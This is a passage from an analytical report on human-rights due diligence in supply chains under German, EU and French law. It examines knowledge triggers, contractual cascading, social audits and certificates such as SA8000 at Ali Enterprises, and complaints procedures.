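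- 15 per cent concerned the companies' own operations.
- 17 per cent concerned direct suppliers.
- 10 per cent, or 29 allegations, explicitly concerned indirect suppliers.
- 21 per cent, or 61 allegations, did not specify the stage of the supply chain.
- 37 per cent concerned harm downstream, after a product or service had left the company.

Blankenbach and Wilks infer that human rights risks are often more probable beyond the first tier, but the count of allegations supports this only weakly. It contains more allegations about direct suppliers than explicitly about indirect ones. Excluding downstream cases, which the German Act does not cover, leaves 181 allegations. Between 16 and 50 per cent of these concerned indirect suppliers, depending on how many of the 61 unspecified cases did. Even a precise share would not show how likely harm is at a given supplier, because the count does not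 include the number of suppliers at each stage. Blankenbach and Wilks themselves call the allegations the tip of the iceberg, since abuse deep in the chain often goes unreported.

The count is better evidence about the quality of outside information. Of the allegations about indirect suppliers or an unspecified stage of the supply chain, 43 per cent named individual suppliers. Another 53 per cent identified both the country or region and the right allegedly violated. Three allegations cited only the poor record of a region or country, and one cited only the risks of a sector. A Rosa Luxemburg Foundation study found labour abuses on five orange farms in South Africa and traced their fruit through packing houses to German supermarkets. Blankenbach and Wilks argue that companies can be expected to have substantiated knowledge in all these cases.

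This finding makes it harder to say that the German trigger lets companies ignore their deeper tiers, but the sample is biased toward this finding. The database lists allegations against particular companies, so in every case somebody had already linked the harm to a German company. If nobody traces the mill's cloth to the retailer, the database will not include the mill's locked exits.

Concern for reputation and pressure from investors can also give a retailer reason to look. If a newspaper connects a fire at the mill with the retailer's coats, customers may not excuse the retailer for never having asked who wove the cloth. An investor who asks for a map of the supply chain can expose the gap before any harm occurs. In the model, if the press uncovered one harm in twenty, the reputational damage would have to exceed EUR 14 million for looking to be cheaper than not looking. A famous brand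 may fear losses on that scale, but a firm that sells unbranded uniforms to hotels probably does not. Publicity can also discourage looking, because a file showing that the retailer knew about the exits and delayed for a year may do more damage than having no file.

### The cost of looking everywhere

The best argument for a knowledge trigger is that a duty to investigate every indirect supplier would waste effort. Suppose the retailer has 2,000 indirect suppliers, each with a one in a thousand chance of serious harm. Investigating all of them at EUR 20,000 each would cost EUR 40 million and find about two harms, or about EUR 20 million per harm. Investigating only suppliers like the mill, where the chance is one in ten, would cost about EUR 200,000 per harm found.

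This is a good argument against an unlimited duty, but the Directive does not impose one. Its scoping exercise is meant to use information the retailer can easily get to separate the mill from the 2,000 others. A knowledge trigger also saves the EUR 40 million, but it misses the mill unless somebody reports it. Scoping can also fail, because public data are likely to be poorest where inspectors, journalists and unions cannot work freely, and even a careful retailer could overlook a dangerous district there.

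### Signs of deliberate ignorance

The existence of this incentive does not show that companies act on it. The Resource Centre's count cannot settle this, because it ends a year before the German Act applied and covers what others alleged, not what companies chose to find out. From outside, a retailer that has never mapped its mills looks the same whether it wanted to avoid a duty or to save EUR 20,000. In the patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court could infer the motive from what the company had hidden from its own lawyer. The nearest equivalent in a supply chain would be a buyer who tells an inspector to skip the mill, or a legal department that advises against asking the garment maker for its suppliers' names.

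Comparing companies on either side of the German size threshold is another way to look for deliberate avoidance of knowledge. Companies with 1,000 to 2,999 employees in Germany came under the Act in 2024, while those with 900 did not. If the larger companies then asked fewer questions about their indirect suppliers than similar companies just below the threshold, the knowledge trigger would be a likely cause. If they asked more, complaints procedures, official warnings and fear of bad publicity would seem to outweigh the trigger's effect.

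## Can contracts carry the duty up the chain?

Even a retailer that wants to know about the mill usually has to work through the garment maker, because it has no contract with the mill. The standard tool is contractual cascading, in which a buyer requires its supplier to accept certain duties and impose them on its own suppliers, who must do the same. The German Act and the Directive both use it, but neither lets a company rely on it alone.

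### From the code of conduct to the farm

For the coats, cascading takes four steps:

1. The retailer writes a code of conduct that bans child labour and locked fire exits, and attaches it to its purchase contract with the garment maker.
2. The garment maker promises to follow the code in its own factory and to obtain the same promise from the mill.
3. The mill promises the garment maker to follow the code and to obtain the same promise from the cotton farms.
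4. The farms promise the mill that they will not employ children.

As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue on it. If a farm promises a mill that it won't employ children and then does, the mill can sue. But the mill has little reason to do so, because the cotton is as good as any other and the mill would struggle to prove a loss.

The retailer can sue only the garment maker, and the result depends on what the garment maker promised. If the garment maker guaranteed that nobody in the chain employs children, it is in breach, even if it has never heard of the farm. If it promised only to pass the clause on, and did so, the retailer has no claim against anyone.

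Even a guarantee may not help the retailer much under ordinary sales law, because goods can match their specification exactly however they were made. *Balancing Buyer and Supplier Responsibilities*, by Snyder, Maslow and Dadush, gives the example of perfectly stitched soccer balls sewn by enslaved children. The paper presents model clauses from a working group of the American Bar Association (ABA). Under these clauses, a breach of the supplier's code makes the goods defective, so the buyer can reject them.

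Some businesses also fail to pass the clause on. Suppose the retailer's buyers, the garment maker and the mill each include it 80 per cent of the time. About half of the chains (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) would then have it at every step. Adding a cotton trader between the mill and the farm, with the same 80 per cent rate, lowers the share to 41 per cent. To cover 80 per cent of three-step chains, each business would have to include the clause 93 per cent of the time.

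This calculation assumes that the gaps are random, but a mill that locks its exits has more reason than others to avoid signing, so the half of the chains without the clause may contain more than half of the harm. Mills also blend cotton from many farms. If a mill buys from fifty farms, each with an 80 per cent chance of signing, about forty will sign, and the chance that all fifty do is roughly one in 70,000. The retailer could hardly claim that the clause covers all the cotton in a particular coat.

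### Ways to reach past the garment maker

A contract can give third parties the right to enforce it. The mill's contract with a farm could name the retailer, which could then sue the farm directly. *Towards Operationalizing Human Rights and Environmental Protection in Supply Chains* suggests naming the workers instead, since the promises are meant to benefit them. Workers have the strongest reason to sue, but they need to know the contract exists and be able to afford a lawyer. The retailer also does not write the mill's contracts, so those contracts may omit a third-party right, just as they may omit the code.

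Many buyers would resist giving workers such rights. According to Snyder and colleagues, a US buyer that voluntarily takes steps to protect its suppliers' workers may become liable to those workers if it does so carelessly. The ABA clauses therefore include disclaimers under which the buyer accepts no contractual duties beyond those the contract states. The disclaimers let buyers investigate their supply chains with less legal risk, but they can also limit who may sue. How far clauses protect a company from liability under European law is a separate question.

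Audit rights have the same weakness as the code. The garment maker can promise that the retailer's inspectors may enter the mill, but that promise does not bind the mill. BAFA's 2023 guidance, *Collaboration in the supply chain between obliged enterprises and their suppliers*, notes that contracts at the expense of third parties are generally invalid. The garment maker must therefore get the mill's consent first. Excessive audit rights may also be void under the German rules on standard terms.

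The retailer can also ask for a say in which subcontractors the garment maker uses. *The European Model Clauses (EMCs) for Responsible and Sustainable Supply Chains* (2024), a consultation draft from the European Working Group for Responsible and Sustainable Supply Chains, includes an optional clause that requires the supplier to tell the buyer before it awards a subcontract. The buyer may refuse if it has a clear and well-founded human rights or environmental concern about the subcontractor. This would help if the garment maker wanted to send half the coats to an unregistered workshop.

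For cloth, the retailer could go further and approve only mills that sign its code themselves. This removes one step from the cascade and gives the retailer a promise it can enforce directly. The mill would probably remain an indirect supplier under both laws, because a signed code is not a contract to supply cloth and the Directive expressly provides for assurances from indirect partners.

### What the two laws require

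Section 6(4) of the German Act lists contractual assurances among the preventive measures for direct suppliers, along with careful selection, training and agreed controls. The garment maker must promise to meet the retailer's expectations and address them appropriately along the supply chain. The Act does not prescribe how, so the garment maker could bind the mill by contract or perhaps choose its mills more carefully.

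The Directive is more specific. Articles 10(2)(b) and 11(3)(c) require a company, where relevant, to seek an assurance from a direct partner that it will ensure compliance with the company's code. Ensuring compliance includes obtaining corresponding assurances from the partner's own partners, as far as their work is part of the company's chain of activities. So the retailer does not need a promise from a mill that weaves only for the garment maker's other customers.

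The duty is only to seek assurances, and a garment maker with a full order book may refuse to give them. If the required measures fail to prevent or end the harm, Articles 10(4) and 11(5) allow but do not oblige the company to seek assurances from an indirect partner, such as a mill. The Directive thus treats a direct promise from the mill as a fallback, although it would be easier to enforce than one passed through the garment maker.

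Under European Union law, a company that obtains assurances from a small or medium-sized firm must use fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and pay for any independent checks on the firm. If compliance would threaten the firm's survival, the company must give it targeted financial support where necessary, such as a low-interest loan or a guarantee of further orders.

The support rule covers any small business partner, so a small mill or farm could benefit from it. The fair-terms rule probably protects them less, because its most natural reading covers contracts and assurances that the retailer itself obtains. The mill gets its terms from the garment maker, which may have no duties under the Directive.

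The retailer's contract should also let it suspend orders, because the Directive may require suspension when other measures have failed. Member states must provide this option in contracts governed by their laws. If the law of the garment maker's country governs the coat contract, the retailer may have to add it.

The Commission must publish guidance on voluntary model clauses by 26 July 2027. According to the Directive's preamble, quoted in the Responsible Contracting Project's *The European Model Clauses (EMCs)*, this guidance should reflect the principle that assurances alone cannot satisfy the due diligence standards. The preamble creates no separate duty, but the articles require companies to accompany every assurance with measures to verify it.

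### What a company may not demand from its suppliers

BAFA published its guidance more than half a year after the German Act began to apply, when many large companies had already sent their suppliers new codes. It objects to several common demands:

- A company may not transfer its own duties under the Act to suppliers.
- It may not replace its risk analysis with a supplier's guarantee that the supply chain is free of risk.
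- It goes too far if it asks a supplier to confirm in writing that it meets all relevant human rights and environmental rules.
- It cannot satisfy its duty to run a complaints procedure by pointing to a supplier's procedure.

BAFA's guidance includes a sample of an unsuitable code. In it, a supplier outside the Act's scope agrees to analyse and rank the risks in its supply chains, prevent and remedy violations, and set up a complaints procedure. These are essentially the duties the Act places on companies within its scope. The buyer may prescribe specific measures but promises nothing in the excerpt. According to the guidance, using such a code could lead to an inspection of the buyer.

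In another example, a company sends the same questionnaire and assurance to every supplier, including a law firm and an IT provider in Germany, and threatens consequences if they don't reply. Under the Act, assurances should follow from the company's own risk analysis. The coat retailer could therefore ask the garment maker to buy only from mills that keep their exits open at night, explain why, and offer to help pay for new doors. It should not ask the label printer for a promise about forced labour in its paper supply if there is no sign of that risk.

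A supplier may also refuse. If the retailer made an unreasonable request, such as for a promise whose cost the purchase price does not cover, it cannot use the refusal as evidence that it tried. BAFA advises suppliers not to vouch for things they cannot know or control, which for a garment maker would include most of what happens on the farms.

The law firm Linklaters, which advises companies, objects that this leaves them unsure what they may ask. Companies often have tens of thousands of direct suppliers, and BAFA wants them to explain individual requests for information. Linklaters also expects stronger clauses to be difficult to add later, because a supplier may refuse to renegotiate. This objection is reasonable, since the retailer has little to bargain with if it first hears about the locked exits halfway through a three-year contract. But a narrow clause requiring the garment maker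 to cooperate when a serious risk emerges would cover this case without listing every conceivable duty.

### The trickle-down complaint

Small firms outside the German Act's scope complain that the duties reach them anyway, through their customers' contracts. DIHK's *LkSG*, a position statement from the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, calls this the "trickle-down effect". It argues that information requests and passed-on duties heavily burden business partners, and that the government's amendment gives suppliers no relief. DIHK wants Germany to abolish the Act, or at least ease it further, so it has an interest in emphasising the burden.

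The complaint is plausible, because cascading multiplies paperwork. Suppose the label printer has 40 corporate customers and 30 suppliers of its own. If each customer asks the printer to pass on a different code, the printer has to collect 1,200 promises. With one common code, it would need only 30.

DIHK proposes standardised self-assessments and digital tools. BAFA also recommends common questionnaires, which a trade association could develop, but wants companies to decide first which suppliers need to answer them. A standard form sent to every supplier would take the printer less time, but the printer would still have to answer questions about risks it does not have. The Directive's limits on information requests should reduce this problem for the companies it covers.

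No rule requires the retailer to make the label printer conduct a full risk analysis. But a blanket clause takes a company little effort to send and protects its compliance department from the accusation that it did nothing. Such clauses may well remain common as long as the authorities rarely intervene.

### One-sided and shared clauses

In a traditional, one-sided clause, the supplier guarantees compliance and the buyer may terminate if anything goes wrong. Dadush and Schönfelder (2026) argue in *Moving Toward Shared Responsibility* that such clauses encourage suppliers to hide problems, because admitting them could mean losing the contract. The clauses also let a buyer demand a living wage while paying a price that cannot cover it. Dadush and Schönfelder base this on discussions with dozens of companies. They also help draft the European Model Clauses, an alternative to one-sided clauses,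 so they have a stake in the argument.

The European draft divides the work between buyer and supplier:

| Situation | One-sided clause | European draft |
|---|---|---|
| The garment maker has to deal with the mill | It guarantees that the mill will comply | It uses its best efforts and keeps a record of failed attempts to agree a contract |
| The retailer changes the order at short notice | The garment maker must deliver and still meet the code | Both discuss the likely harm, and if they find no solution, the garment maker may stop work without penalty |
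| Meeting the code costs money | The garment maker pays | The parties agree a price that covers these costs, including progress towards a living wage |
| A party breaks its promises | The retailer may terminate at once | The party in default has a period to put things right before it counts as a breach of contract |

The record of failed attempts would be especially useful to the coat retailer. If a fifth of the mills refuse to sign, the retailer could identify them and look at them first.

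The best-efforts duty covers the supplier's suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, as long as they act in connection with the contract. In the simple coat chain, the duty reaches the farm, but if a cotton trader stands between the farm and the mill, the farm is one step beyond its reach. Either way, a farm that sells into the world market might not be acting in connection with the coat contract.

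The ABA clauses made a similar change between their first and second versions. The first version required suppliers to give guarantees that both sides might know to be false. In the second, buyer and supplier both commit to human rights due diligence, and the buyer can lose its right to reject the goods if its own purchasing practices were irresponsible. A code for buyers in Business Law Today, the ABA journal, commits buyers to telling potential suppliers in advance that they will have to pass the standards on beyond tier one, and to supporting them.

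Shared clauses also have weaknesses. "Best efforts" is vague, and a garment maker that sent the mill one email might claim to have met the standard. A guarantee is easier to enforce and puts more pressure on the garment maker to choose its mills carefully. But a garment maker that reports a locked exit under a strict guarantee provides evidence against itself, much as a company does when it monitors its staff under strict liability.

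Money may also pass up the chain less easily than duties. If the retailer pays EUR 1 more per coat for safer production, the garment maker might keep it and pass only the clause on to the mill. The European draft calls for written contracts with duties for both sides further up the chain, but only where the length and scope of the relationship and the risks make them appropriate. In its guidance, BAFA tells companies to watch what their demands cost suppliers deeper in the chain, who may have less bargaining power.

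The final version of the European clauses, due in the last quarter of 2026, will not be an official EU document. According to the Responsible Contracting Project, which coordinated the consultation, the drafters are cooperating with the Commission, but the Commission is preparing its guidance independently. Companies would not be required to use either the clauses or the guidance.

### Do the clauses change anything at the mill?

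Supplier codes of conduct are widespread, but that does not show that they work. *Why Do Supplier Codes of Conduct Fail to Improve Supply Chains?*, an article from the University of Arkansas's Walton College of Business, reports that labour violations persist despite the codes. It finds that most organisations impose rules on their suppliers, while better performers set goals with them. The persistence of violations is weak evidence against codes, since conditions might be worse without them. Better-run companies may also be more likely to cooperate with suppliers, so cooperation may not explain their better performance.

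In the summer of 2020, Snyder and colleagues consulted people across the trade, including large Western buyers, auditors, trade unions, and suppliers from several East and South Asian countries. Afterwards they had no doubt that buyers' demands on price, production times and late changes can often cause or contribute to violations, though they acknowledge that the consultations were not necessarily rigorous enough to support general findings. The consultations also concerned the causes of violations, not how many second-tier or third-tier suppliers had received a clause or complied with it.

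An example in BAFA's guidance shows how a contractual promise can fail even at a direct supplier in Germany. A food retailer has bought asparagus and strawberries from a regional farm for years. The farm's contract requires it to pay the minimum wage. The retailer has the right to visit unannounced but never does. After media reports, an inspection confirms that the farm underpays its seasonal workers. The retailer had kept paying the same prices while the minimum wage rose, so the farm could not afford the increase. The two then agree on prices that cover the farm's costs and rise with the minimum wage.

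At the mill, the garment maker would have to use the inspection right and renegotiate the price, and it has less reason than the food retailer to do either. To measure a clause's effect there, researchers would need to compare mills that received it with similar mills that did not, and inspect both groups rather than rely on the mills' own reports. They would also need to record prices, because if a mill gets the clause and better-paid orders together, either could explain an improvement.

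## Can audits and certificates verify the deeper tiers?

The retailer would have to inspect the mill to check whether the clause it sent up the chain has had any effect. Companies usually leave such inspections to commercial firms, which carry out social audits that check a workplace against a buyer's code or a published standard. A site that passes an audit against a published standard may receive a certificate, which it can show to every buyer.

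### How a social audit works

Either the buyer or the supplier can order the audit. The coat retailer might hire a firm to inspect the garment maker, or tell the garment maker to hire and pay one itself. The auditors usually meet the managers, walk through the building, compare the payroll with the time cards and interview some of the workers. They then list any violations and set deadlines for correcting them. A routine audit often takes a day or two, but a certification audit can take longer.

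One of the best-known standards is SA8000, which Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit, created for factories. It covers areas including health and safety, wages and working hours. Type Investigations' *The factory oversight industry protects profits not people* (2020) reports that manufacturers rarely approach an inspection firm directly. They usually hire a consultant, who coaches them, connects them with an approved firm and sees the process through. Both the consultant and the firm then have a commercial reason to want the factory to pass. SAI is supposed to intervene if an inspection firm does poor work, but it also receives an annual commission.

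An audit covers one site on particular days. The garment maker's SA8000 certificate applies to its own factory, so the retailer would need a separate audit of the mill. A daytime audit would also miss the locked fire exits, because the mill locks them only during the night shift.

Farms are even harder to verify, because auditors usually visit only a sample. If children work on five of the fifty farms that supply the mill and auditors visit eight at random, the chance that they miss all five is about 40 per cent, even if they recognise child labour whenever they see it.

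### Following certified cotton through the chain

Some certificates apply to goods instead of factories. A cotton scheme, for example, certifies farms, then requires the businesses that trade, spin and weave the cotton to keep records of it.

Under segregated supply, certified cotton stays physically apart from other cotton all the way to the coat. The trader needs separate storage and the mill needs separate production runs. If any business mixes the two, the cloth can no longer carry the claim. The retailer pays more but knows that all the cotton in its coats came from certified farms, though not necessarily which ones.

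Under mass balance, businesses may mix certified and uncertified cotton as long as they track the quantities. Suppose the mill buys 100 tonnes of cotton, 40 of them certified, and loses 10 per cent in production. It may then sell cloth equivalent to 36 tonnes of cotton as certified, whichever cotton the cloth contains. The retailer's payment supports the certified farms, but its coats could contain cotton that children picked on an uncertified farm.

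Mass balance can still be useful to a retailer that wants to improve conditions in a cotton region, since it creates demand for certified cotton without requiring separate storage. But it is weak evidence about the retailer's own supply, and it depends on honest records. An auditor at the mill can compare purchases with sales, but only a central register would show that a trader had sold the same certified tonne to two mills.

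### A permitted tool under both laws

The German Act requires companies to agree on controls with their direct suppliers, and companies can use audits or certificates for those controls. The Act does not treat a certificate as proof that a company has met its duties. BAFA does not accept a supplier's guarantee as a substitute for risk analysis, so it would have little reason to accept a certificate that the supplier paid for instead.

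The EU Directive has more detailed rules. A company may use independent third parties or industry schemes to verify contractual assurances. Article 3 requires the verifier to be objective, completely independent from the company, free from conflicts of interest, experienced in environmental or human rights matters, and accountable for the quality of its work.

These requirements must allow the buyer to pay the verifier, because the Directive itself makes the buyer pay when the supplier is a small or medium-sized firm. Payment by the supplier looks more doubtful. An auditor hired by the garment maker is independent of the retailer, but it may lose a customer if it reports too much.

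Under Article 20, a company may join an industry or multi-stakeholder initiative, or use the initiative's risk analysis, after assessing whether the initiative is appropriate. It must then monitor whether the measures work and take further ones where necessary. If an initiative rated the mill's district as safe while public statistics showed frequent factory fires, the retailer could not rely on the rating alone. The supervisory authority could still investigate the retailer, and a court could hold it liable.

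The Commission must issue guidance that sets criteria for judging whether schemes and verifiers are fit for purpose and explains how to monitor the accuracy and integrity of verification. Article 20 sets no deadline for it. Until the guidance appears, each company has to decide for itself what makes a scheme good enough.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. The factory made cheap jeans, mostly for the German retailer KiK. It had received an SA8000 certificate three weeks before the fire.

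*Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*, a New York Times report by Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) that Pakistan Today reprinted as *Safety Last*, describes how the factory got its certificate. SAI had written the standard, and its compliance affiliate licensed firms to inspect factories. One of them, the Italian company RINA, passed the work on to a local partner, RI&CA, with which it dealt by telephone or at meetings outside Pakistan. RINA issued the certificate without ever visiting the factory.

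Inspections by the local firm, RI&CA, led to 118 SA8000 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012. Bureau Veritas, a larger competitor, awarded 46 over a period twice as long, so RI&CA's yearly rate was about five times as high. The Pakistani government subsidised SA8000 inspections by up to 400,000 rupees (USD 4,100), but paid the full amount only if the factory passed.

Several inspectors visited the factory in the two years before the fire, and their results conflict:

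| When | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 | Abdulrauf Shaikh, for a European clothing company considering the factory | A locked fire exit both times |
| December 2011 | An independent auditor, for KiK | No fire safety findings left, after four audits |
| 25 June to 5 July 2012 | RI&CA, for RINA | SA8000 certificate on 20 August |
| July 2012 | Shaikh again | A locked fire exit |

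The December result comes from KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi [Pakistan]* (2014), in which the company said it had placed its orders in good faith. The conflict does not prove that any auditor lied, because a manager can unlock a door before an expected visit and lock it again afterwards. But Shaikh told the journalists that when he raised the problems, the owners replied that they had the SA8000 certificate and did not care whether he passed them.

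During the fire, survivors found exits locked and windows barred. WSR Network, a group that campaigns for worker-led monitoring, cites workers who told the New York Times they had been forced to lie to foreign buyers' auditors.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with SA8000 when it was audited and that photographs taken after the fire show substantially different conditions from those at the audit. Shaikh's July visit makes this harder to believe, though the evidence from that visit rests on his own account. The audit report could help settle the matter, but RINA says it cannot release the report for legal reasons.

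The cause of the fire is also uncertain. JURIST's *Pakistan court sentences 2 to death for 2012 factory fire* (2020) reports that an anti-terrorism court found that two political activists had set it after the owners refused to pay extortion money. Pakistan's Supreme Court gave both men the benefit of the doubt and acquitted them on 10 June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). Even if the fire was arson, that would not excuse the problems with the exits. In *Outsourcing risk*, Forensic Architecture simulated the smoke and the evacuation and concluded that design and management decisions had increased the death toll. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights commissioned the simulation for a lawsuit it supported against KiK, but the conclusion fits what survivors described.

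### The complaint against the certifier

In September 2018 an association of survivors and bereaved families, together with unions and NGOs, complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point. Countries that adhere to the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run these offices to mediate complaints about companies, but the offices cannot award damages. According to OECD Watch, the complainants argued that RINA should have noticed child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, and demanded improvements before granting the certificate.

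Two conciliation meetings in 2019 led to draft settlement terms under which RINA would have paid USD 400,000, roughly USD 1,500 for each person who died, and worked to improve certification. *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, by Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the complainants, reports that the complainants signed in March 2020 but RINA refused, and indicates that the payment was the main obstacle.

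The Italy National Contact Point (2020) then recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability, and carry out due diligence suited to high-risk countries. It could not publish the conciliator's report because RINA objected. By August 2022 RINA had updated its risk management and donated money to a school in Lahore, but had made no gesture to the families.

The scheme changed after the fire. SAI and its compliance affiliate announced in December 2012 that RINA would issue no more SA8000 certificates in Pakistan, and RINA suspended its relationship with the local partner. RINA says the affiliate then significantly revised the standard, especially on fire safety.

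Ali Enterprises supplied KiK directly, and KiK had it audited repeatedly. A mill that deals only with the garment maker would normally get less attention. The certificate also depended on a chain of organizations, from SAI to its affiliate to RINA to RI&CA, and a buyer who saw it had no obvious way of knowing who had inspected the factory.

The Rana Plaza collapse killed 1,134 workers seven months after the Karachi fire. The Clean Clothes Campaign states that auditing companies had assessed the factories at Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza as safe. But social auditors are not structural engineers, so a factory could pass an audit of wages, hours and fire extinguishers while its pillars were failing.

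### What auditors write down

Disasters show that audits can fail, but not how often or why. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. The auditors reported fewer violations when:

- a member of the team had audited the same supplier before
- the team had less experience or less training in auditing
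- all the auditors were men
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer

The data cover what auditors recorded, not actual conditions in the factories. A supplier that sees the same auditor every year may have improved between audits. Improvement is a less plausible explanation for the results of all-male teams, because the auditors' gender does not make a factory safer. Payment is harder to interpret, because a supplier that volunteers to pay could be better run. But Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient towards clients who paid them.

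Returning auditors may focus on the problems they found last time and come to see things as the managers do. Experience can help, though, because auditors learn, for example, how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the visit.

The same skill helps auditors detect falsified records. Khalid Nadvi, who studies monitoring at the University of Manchester, told the New York Times that factories often know when inspectors are coming, coach their workers and may keep two sets of books. His remark does not show how common each practice is. An auditor who suspects a false time card can compare it with production records or the log of broken needles, where an entry dated on a supposed day off would show that people worked that day.

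### Orders that leave the audited factory

Even a perfect audit of the garment maker is of little use if the garment maker subcontracts the coats to another factory. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined more than 30,000 clothing orders handled by a global supply chain manager and found that suppliers had subcontracted 36 per cent of them without authorisation. The orders all came through one intermediary, so the share across the industry could be quite different.

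SOMO's *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry* explains that manufacturers secretly subcontract work to meet tight deadlines or complete unexpected orders. After the November 2012 fire at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh, which killed more than a hundred workers, two companies said that they had no relationship with the factory and that suppliers had placed the companies' orders there without permission.

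Buyers could use data they already hold to flag orders likely to be made elsewhere, for instance by tracking suppliers' workloads, product categories and average prices, according to a summary of the same study in UCLA Anderson Review. If the coat retailer wants 50,000 coats in a month from a factory that has never sewn more than 30,000, it can see without an auditor that something may be wrong. The warning would identify the order, but the retailer would still have to find the workshop.

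### Newer criticism

Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (June 2025) argues that audits fail to detect even extreme and systemic abuse. The report relies on particular cases, so it cannot show how often a certificate at a spinning or weaving mill is wrong.

A dispute from the same summer shows why that would be difficult to measure. The Swedish group Swedwatch and its Pakistani partner reported widespread labour abuses in Pakistan's home textile industry. SAI (2025) replied that it could not check whether any of the factories held a valid SA8000 certificate because Swedwatch had withheld their names, a decision SAI called understandable. Naming the factories would have let SAI compare its certificates with the findings, but might have exposed the workers who had talked.

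### The case for audits

ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* cites an analysis of reports on the audit-sharing platform Sedex that counted 235,000 violations over three years, of which only 935, or 0.4 per cent, were specific to gender. Auditors can see a missing fire extinguisher, but they learn about harassment only if somebody tells them. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Can you improve social auditing to detect gender issues more effectively* describes a pilot that detected many more gender risks after it trained auditors and changed the report forms. Audits therefore miss at least some gender problems because of their method, which companies can change.

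Abolishing audits could also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. SAI's founder, Alice Tepper Marlin, warned after the Karachi fire that without certification, clothing orders and jobs might leave Pakistan and Bangladesh. She has an obvious interest in the scheme, but a buyer with no information about a country's factories might prefer to order elsewhere. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies several conditions under which codes and monitoring are more likely to accompany better labour standards, but this association does not show that monitoring alone caused the improvement.

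Unannounced visits and interviews away from the factory would address the weaknesses most directly. Unannounced visits give managers less time to unlock doors and coach workers. At the mill, some would have to be at night, and the contract would have to let the auditors in at once, since ten minutes at the gate is enough to remove a padlock. Interviewing workers off-site, without managers and in the workers' own language, makes it harder for the mill to control the answers.

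Buyers can also pool their audits. Twenty brands that would each pay for one audit day at the mill every year could together pay for ten two-day visits, spread over different shifts. The auditors would then work for the buyers instead of the mill, and the brands could demand repairs jointly. The Directive makes sharing easier by letting a small or medium-sized supplier pass the results of an independent check to other companies if it pays part of the cost or the buyer agrees.

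Pooling audits also carries a risk. At Ali Enterprises, an inspector working for another potential customer reported the locked exit in the same month the certification audit ended. If all twenty brands had relied on the same certificate, perhaps nobody would have sent him. A pool should therefore change its auditors regularly and pay a second firm for occasional checks. Audits of metal smelters under conflict minerals rules carry a similar risk, since a mistake in one smelter's audit affects every company that buys its metal.

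More audit visits can help only to a point. Auret van Heerden of the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring organisation, said in Clifford and Greenhouse (2013), *Fast and Flawed Inspections of Factories Abroad*, that there would never be enough inspectors to keep factories compliant, and that what works is giving workers a voice. The mill's weavers would know about a locked exit on the first night, while an auditor might not return for a year.

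## Do complaints procedures reveal harm at indirect suppliers?

Weavers who know about a locked exit need someone to tell and the courage to speak up. All three laws therefore require companies to open a channel for reports. In Germany, these reports matter most for indirect suppliers, because a company's duty to act on problems at those suppliers depends on what it knows.

### The channels

Section 8 of the German Act requires companies to have a procedure for reporting risks and violations, and section 9(1) extends it to harm at indirect suppliers. The company must publish the rules, put impartial people in charge, keep the identity of anyone who makes a report confidential, and protect them from punishment. Under section 8(5), it must check at least once a year that the procedure works. The government expects companies to discuss the design with the people who might use it, according to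 Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand der Umsetzung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2024), a reply to parliamentary questions.

People can also go to BAFA. Under Section 14, it has to decide on applications but follows up tips at its discretion. The Directive makes a similar distinction between complaints and notifications to companies. The French law requires only an alert mechanism that collects reports about risks, and leaves the details to the company and its unions.

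| Channel | Who may use it | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Company procedure (German Act) | People with information about a risk or violation | Confirmation of receipt and a discussion of the facts |
| Application to BAFA | A person who can substantiate that a company's breach of duty has violated their rights, or is about to | A decision from BAFA, and the rights of a party to the case |
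| Tip to BAFA | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | No right to a review or an answer |
| Complaint (Directive) | Affected people and their representatives, unions in the chain, and experienced NGOs on environmental harm | Reasons for the decision, follow-up on request, and a meeting about severe harm |
| Notification (Directive) | Anyone with information or concerns, anonymously or confidentially | The company may report back but does not have to |
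| Alert mechanism (French law) | Not specified in the statute | Not specified in the statute |

### From a report to a duty

BVG's *Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)* (2024), the complaints rules of Berlin's public transport company, sets out a typical route:

1. A compliance officer or ombudsperson receives the report, confirms receipt within seven days and makes a first check of its plausibility.
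2. If there is an initial suspicion, the human rights officer examines the report more closely.
3. The responsible department looks into the facts.
4. The same department draws up a plan of measures.
5. The compliance office closes the case.

The whole process takes about six months. If the coat retailer followed the same steps, its duty to act on the weaver's report would probably begin during step one or two, because it would have substantiated knowledge by then. It could not wait until step four to ask the garment maker about the exits.

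If the retailer ignores her, the weaver can apply to BAFA. She must substantiate that the retailer's own failure has put her at risk, although she can hardly know how a retailer in Germany manages its suppliers. BAFA eases this burden a little by requiring only that it seem possible the retailer contributed to the risk. If her application meets the conditions, BAFA reviews the retailer. Otherwise, it considers whether to act on its own initiative.

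Under Article 14 of the Directive, a well-founded complaint counts as an identified harm, and the company must take appropriate measures. This duty starts later than the German one in one respect, because the company must first accept that the complaint is well founded. But an unproven complaint could still give reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk, which would oblige the company to reassess under Article 15.

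Neither route guarantees the weaver compensation from the retailer. Article 12 of the Directive requires a company to provide a remedy only for harm that it caused or jointly caused. If the mill alone caused the harm, the retailer may help voluntarily or use its influence to make the mill pay.

### What BAFA has counted

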